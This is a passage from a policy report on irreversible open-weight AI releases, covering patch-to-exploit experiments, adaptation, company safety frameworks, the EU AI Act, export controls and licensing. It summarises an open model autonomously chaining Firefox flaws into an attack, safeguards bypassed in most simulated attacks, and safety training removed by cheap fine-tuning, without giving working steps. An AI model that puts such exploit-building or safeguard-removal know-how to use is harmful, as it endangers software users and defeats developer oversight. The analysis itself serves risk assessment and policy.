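KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes how researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the public information available up to that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and left it to work alone. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified which ones mattered for security and combined several flaws into one attack. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files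 from the visitor's computer.

The attack worked on all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Mozilla fixed a flaw essential to the attacks on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on a similar attack on Chrome, which failed. Well-defended software can therefore still resist attacks by this model, though a stronger model might succeed.

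How long an attacker can exploit a flaw depends on how quickly the attack is written and how quickly users install the fix. If a fix becomes public on day 0 and a user installs it on day 14, an expert who needs 12 days to write an attack has two days to use it, while an attacker whose model needs one day has 13. If Mozilla could get the fix to the user by day 2, the attacker with the model would have only one day. Epoch AI recommends shortening the gap between a fix's publication and its installation. It also advises against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

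Hosted models can also exploit the delay before users install security fixes. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. Faster updates would therefore be worthwhile even if nobody released another open-weight model.

### Police and courts

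The law against breaking into a computer applies whether the attacker uses a hosted model, a downloaded one or none, and fear of punishment can prevent some attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the military idea of deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which makes the act harder to carry out.

An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record of their requests with a provider, so investigators lose one source of evidence. They may still identify the attacker through payments, purchases of materials and traces on the victim's network. Long after a model is released, legislatures can also increase penalties or agree to help one another with foreign suspects.

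Punishment works best on people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. It has little effect on a government's own hackers or on someone willing to die in an attack. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. So the harms that most worry safety researchers may come from people the law does little to deter. Similarly, Gomes argues that civil liability gives companies an incentive to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

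### Societal adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues call such measures societal adaptation. They divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety measures act on the first two stages. Adaptation is meant to reduce the damage once a capability exists and has spread. They draw a comparison with climate policy, in which people cut emissions but also build flood defences.

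They describe three kinds of adaptation, with the example of criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its employees to recognise such emails and let very few of them see sensitive files.
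- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief would not know which to trust.

The three act on different parts of a simple formula:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new open-weight model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm rises to $40 million. Defences that halve the chance of success and remedies that halve the damage from each success would bring it back to $10 million, without anyone recalling the model.

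Bernardi and colleagues give two main reasons for investing in adaptation. First, training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time, so more people will be able to build dangerous ones and governments will struggle to supervise them all. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Second, adaptation can make it safer to publish weights, whereas the main alternative is to restrict openness and lose its benefits.

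Their paper is a guide to possible measures and does not assess how well any particular one works. The argument is weakest where a single success would be catastrophic, because society would have no chance to learn from the first attack. It also largely leaves out timing. A release can increase the number of attempts within days, while a hospital may take years to replace its equipment.

Developers currently try to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted users through its Project Glasswing programme, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had similarly strong abilities. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by only two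 weeks, which gave defenders less time.

Thinking Machines Lab thinks a developer should ask whether "the ecosystem" is ready as well as whether the model is safe. Readiness here means layers of defence, such as organisations that repair systems early or catch attacks in progress, and research into defensive AI tools. A model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later if these defences improve, even if its weights stay the same. A model that was safe enough when released can also become too dangerous if defences decay.

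### The dispute of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. It also argues that open models would let many teams find flaws and develop safeguards, while a few closed models would be single points of failure that criminals could breach or that could fail without outsiders noticing.

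Amodei replied a few days later. He agreed that open weights expand access, encourage competition and give customers more control, and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". He wanted each model tested before release to settle such questions.

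Both sides have money at stake, since at least eight of the signatories were selling access to Kimi K3 in October and Anthropic competes with open-weight models. Their arguments have to be judged on the evidence, which differs by type of harm.

AI has helped software defenders a great deal. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

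These results support the letter's claim that defenders need capable models, but not that the weights have to be public, since Anthropic hosts both models. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence for openness, because hosted models blocked the investigators' requests and GLM-5.2 did not. The break-in also supports the letter's warning about closed models, because the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models. But a host could avoid blocking investigators' requests by approving them in advance, and investigators would then have less need for a downloadable model.

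The Firefox experiment supports Amodei. Although Mozilla found and repaired flaws quickly, an open-weight model turned the repairs into attacks before users received them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also describes a disagreement about speed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since browser makers may gain from open models while hospitals lose.

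The case for a defender's advantage is much weaker in biology. Software makers can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case for a defence, and he still says a defence would take several years. His reply offers no experiment showing that a model can help produce such a virus, so it argues only about how bad the outcome could be. The letter gives no evidence about biology. Its examples of defence come from software, where failures are usually easier to repair.

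Sexual images made without consent are another case in which attackers gain more than defenders. Having a copy of the model does not protect the person shown in such an image. The useful defences come from websites that remove the images and courts that punish the people who make them.

### Can a developer still vouch for unmodified copies?

Some people will run the published weights unchanged. For these copies, a developer may still be able to make a trustworthiness argument, which claims that a model behaves well even where it could do harm. A hospital, for example, can check its file against a digital fingerprint from the developer. If they match, tests of the original weights apply to the hospital's copy. If those tests showed that the model doesn't sabotage its users' work, the hospital has some reason to trust it.

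The argument is limited because the hospital's instructions and tools may differ from those in the tests, and the copy it rents may not be the published file. The companies that sold access to Kimi K3 in October ran it in several numerical formats, including one with eight bits per number. Converting the model to another format may not change its behaviour much, but somebody would have to check.

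A model's refusals also work better against accidents than against misuse. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but if its figures are even roughly right, a developer could not assure others that GLM-5.3's refusals would stop someone trying to evade them.

The argument doesn't cover modified copies, because the tests were run on different weights. Modifying a model can be very cheap. Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's own service, using ten training examples and less than $0.20. Someone with a downloaded copy doesn't need such a service. Even if 99.9% of a million copies were unmodified, the other thousand would include the ones most likely to cause serious harm.

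## How do laws and company policies treat irreversible release?

Many large AI companies have published policies on when a model is too dangerous to deploy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes the policies as if-then commitments, in which a company must take measures it specified in advance if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

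### Two routes to deployment

Under a policy of this kind, a company can deploy a model if it uses an inability argument to show that the model is below the threshold. It can still deploy a model above the threshold if it shows that safeguards reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI took the second route with its hosted model Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company concluded that the model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and went ahead with the release.

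A developer who wants to publish weights can rarely do the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims the company might use to show that its safeguards are good enough. The table adds what happens to each claim once anyone can download the model.

| Claim | What the company would argue | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users cannot get harmful help, for example because the model refuses | Users can train refusals away |
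| Usage monitoring | Monitors catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale | The company cannot see private use |
| Trust-based access | The people with access will not misuse the model | Everyone has access |
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself | Can hold, if the tests allowed for fine-tuning and better scaffolds |
| Value or instruction alignment | The model avoids harm, or follows instructions that rule it out | Holds at most for unmodified copies |
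| System oversight | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Each user decides whether to have any |
| System architecture | The model lacks the channels or permissions it would need | Each user decides what to connect |

The last row is an opportunity-based argument in almost the same terms as this report. The only claim that reliably holds after publication is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which is an inability claim. The robustness claim might also hold if the developer had filtered the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but then it would be an inability claim too.

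Under the policy, the decision to release a model's weights therefore depends only on the model's worst-case ability. The company may publish the weights if that ability is below the threshold and must otherwise keep them private.

Errors in that test matter much more when a release can't be undone. Suppose a company's tests wrongly pass 5% of the models they examine, and the company releases 20 models over several years. The chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that publishes its models cannot correct the mistake afterwards, so it should lower the threshold that models must stay under to be published, or require a wider margin below it.

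### What OpenAI, Meta and Amazon require

OpenAI's framework addresses open weights in two places. It treats releasing an existing model's weights as a significant change in deployment, which can require a new review even though the model is the same. It also says testers should match the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model before its weights are released. Both rules apply before publication, and OpenAI followed the second when it tested gpt-oss.

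OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. It promises to follow these improvements and reassess its tests as needed. After a reassessment, OpenAI can place new restrictions on a hosted model, but for gpt-oss it could only issue a warning.

One clause in OpenAI's policy could allow the release of a model above the threshold. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is hard to apply to published weights. OpenAI could release a model that refuses more requests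 than a rival's, but that difference disappears once a user has trained the refusals out of both models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold here is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI promises to choose safeguards that suit how it distributes a model, and not to deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release would no longer hold. The company can use this list to decide when to restrict a hosted model. It can't restrict an open-weight model after release, so it has to be willing to accept any of the listed conditions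 occurring before it releases one.

These texts may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four kinds of protection: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. OpenAI cannot enforce any of these on a downloaded copy of a model.

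Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* explicitly covers open releases. Meta tests a version of each model without its safety measures and assigns a risk level. If a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, Meta deploys it only after putting safeguards in place and validating them. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision. Meta also promises to publish a report on each release, open or closed, and to update it if it later gives the model "more affordances". Meta gives the example of moving a model from closed deployment to open release.

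The example may soon apply to one of Meta's own models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. But Meta promises only to update a report, which may come out at the same time as the weights, too late for outsiders to influence the decision. Meta also tests each model with the scaffolds and tools available "for the proposed deployment scenario". For an open release, those have to include any that users could add.

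Meta's promise to publish is still an improvement, since its policy in July 2025 did not commit the company to any disclosure. *Beyond the Binary* criticized Meta that month for having released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against that policy.

Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon tests models for Critical Capability Thresholds before deployment. In a statement about its Nova models for OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company promises "appropriate safeguards before deploying any model that reaches these thresholds". This promise is clear enough for a hosted model, but it leaves open whether any safeguard could be appropriate for an open-weight model, such as Ergo, above a threshold.

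All of these commitments are voluntary in that each company wrote its own thresholds and judges its own results. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### China

METR's list of twelve policies includes none from a Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Some of these companies have taken precautions before releasing weights, even without a published policy. Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Neither company has committed to repeating these steps.

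The Chinese government has not settled the question either. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them. In the July 2026 speech that Webster examines, Xi Jinping called for openness and the sharing of AI, and his next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. An important Chinese regulation on generative AI also gives development and security "equal emphasis". Some observers nevertheless took Xi's call for openness as a promise to keep releasing weights whatever the risk.

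That regulation, from 2023, applies to both open and closed models. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it deals mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous abilities that might emerge in advanced models. A developer could therefore comply without running the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### Recall under the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Before making a request, the Commission can open a dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine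 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The provider of a hosted model can comply with a restriction, withdrawal or recall by switching the model off in Europe. For published weights, a restriction or withdrawal can stop the provider from offering more downloads, but a recall is supposed to reach copies that people already have. The EU AI Act defines recall, for AI systems, as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A provider cannot do any of these things to a private copy.

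In practice, a recall would probably consist mostly of requests. The provider could delete its own files, ask model-sharing sites to remove re-uploads and cloud companies to stop offering the model, and warn businesses that had built products on it. Most established European companies would comply, because regulators could find and penalise them. Their compliance could greatly reduce accidental harm, such as a faulty model giving dangerous advice through hundreds of apps. A recall would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy, as Microsoft's failure to retrieve WizardLM-2 suggests.

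Article 93 could be more useful during a staged release. If a company already offered a hosted model in Europe and announced a plan to publish the weights, the Commission could evaluate the model and ask the company to wait. But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so officials would have to notice the plan and act quickly.

The Act's other duties start earlier and require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, advises developers of open and closed models to adopt its core safety measures before release. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate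 on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. The Code's measures against theft of the weights stop applying when a developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them.

Some of the Code's routine duties lose much of their value after an open release. OpenAI, for example, promises to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. For an openly released model, an update could do little more than help defenders prepare.

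### The United States

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to wait. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act if they appeared. The threat actor taxonomy notes that official bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it. Waiting for evidence can also be too slow, because evidence from a published model can only affect decisions about later ones.

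An executive order of June 2026 moved government review earlier by calling for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. This is the right time to examine an open-weight model, because the developer can still change it or keep it private. But the order expressly does not require a licence, so a developer with a worrying result could publish anyway. Conner's view that a licensing system exists in practice is based largely on how the government has treated hosted models, including Anthropic's forced withdrawal that month.

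Tests also need a standard for passing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold Chinese models to the same standards as American ones, but that detailed safety standards for American models did not yet exist.

State laws mostly require transparency. California makes frontier developers publish how they manage severe risks. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public results, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Testing every six months is much more useful for hosted models than for published weights, for which testing before release matters most.

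### Why export controls do not reach published weights

Export controls let the government stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad, but they generally exclude anything already public. Under federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software falls outside the controls once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough to meet that condition.

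The US government followed the same principle in its first export control on model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted published models. A developer could therefore remove a model from the rule's scope by publishing it. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

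WilmerHale notes that the exemption depended on the developer's terms for sharing its model, so a download page that forbade users from passing the file on might not have counted as publication. Such a term could keep the model legally under export control while doing almost nothing to stop the file from spreading.

The government could write a special rule to keep weights under control after publication, as it already does for some encryption software and certain computer files that let a machine make a gun. But such a rule would have to deter the first upload. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

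Just Security similarly argues that controls on open models would not fully contain them and would harm innovation and American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing a release method to match, because it is too late to restrict who sees information once it is public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious candidate, because they are physical and a developer needs many of them to train a strong model. In its July statement, Anthropic supports stricter chip controls mainly to slow authoritarian governments, but adds that they would also limit the training of dangerous models beyond the reach of American law. Access to hosted models is another candidate, since a provider can cut off accounts it suspects of distillation. Both controls act before a foreign developer has weights to publish, but they are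 crude, because they slow harmless models along with dangerous ones.

### Mandatory testing and the problem of enforcement

Anthropic's main proposal for reducing misuse is to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Dario Amodei had proposed in June that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and contrasts this with the order against Anthropic's models that month, which cited no standard.

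Testing open-weight models would be much more useful with a power to block release than with only a duty to publish the results. A company that only has to disclose a bad result can still release the model. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail, and addresses journalist Tony Peng's objection that no such ban could work because published weights spread around the world in minutes. On this view, a US ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the weights. Tech Policy Press compares this objection to the argument that gun control disarms only people who obey the law.

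Peng's objection is strong against a ban on using a model that is already public. Amodei agrees that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not affect attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The objection is much weaker against a rule that stops a company from publishing a model. Few companies can train such models, governments know who they are, and an unreleased model has not yet spread.

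A national rule does not solve the problem of foreign developers. If the United States blocked a dangerous American model and a Chinese company published an equally capable one a few months later, the rule would have achieved little beyond that delay. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from an attack. A government can act on models that are not yet public without waiting for an international agreement. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, although they had no power to stop the release.

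### Do testing rules protect large closed developers?

Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules would make it harder for competitors to release models and so entrench the largest companies. Axios notes that developers of closed models could benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, worries about the effect on research, since scientists can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones. In an essay that Fortune describes, Mark Zuckerberg argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

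Even a rule that treats open and closed models identically would affect them differently. Suppose two companies build equally dangerous models and both fail the same test. The company that planned to host its model can add filters and monitoring, retake the test and start selling access. The company that planned to publish its model has to weaken it, present evidence that the first test was wrong, or give up the release. This difference reflects how much control each company keeps after release, but it also gives closed developers a commercial advantage.

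Small developers may also be unable to pay for a test comparable to OpenAI's, which modelled an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. An exemption for weaker models would remove most of this burden, if the government based it on the model's capability and not on the company's size. Publicly funded testers could do the expensive work for small developers whose models are too capable to qualify. These measures would answer much of the complaint about competition, but they would not satisfy someone who objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful models, because an effective safety rule would sometimes have that result.

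Any American licensing rule would also face a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any system for licensing them include free-speech protections whether or not they do. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before somebody speaks. A licensing rule has to apply before release to be effective, so it would be harder to defend in court if weights are speech. Clear standards, short deadlines and a quick appeal would make it easier to defend, and would also guard against the arbitrary decisions that Amodei fears.

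### Graded openness and safer open models

*Beyond the Binary* proposes opening models in tiers according to how safe their developers can show them to be. As in a staged release, a developer whose model was too dangerous for free download could still share it with selected researchers or offer it through an interface. Developers would open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, but testers can rarely provide such evidence for a model close to a dangerous level. A strict reading of this requirement would keep most such models closed, while a loose one could let risk build up through many small steps.

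Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise leave the field to China. Government money could pay for data filtering and other protections that must be built in during the original training. Businesses and researchers might well choose the safer models if they were as good and as cheap, which would reduce accidents. Someone planning an attack would choose the most dangerous model available, so the policy would do less to prevent deliberate misuse unless Chinese developers adopted the same protections.
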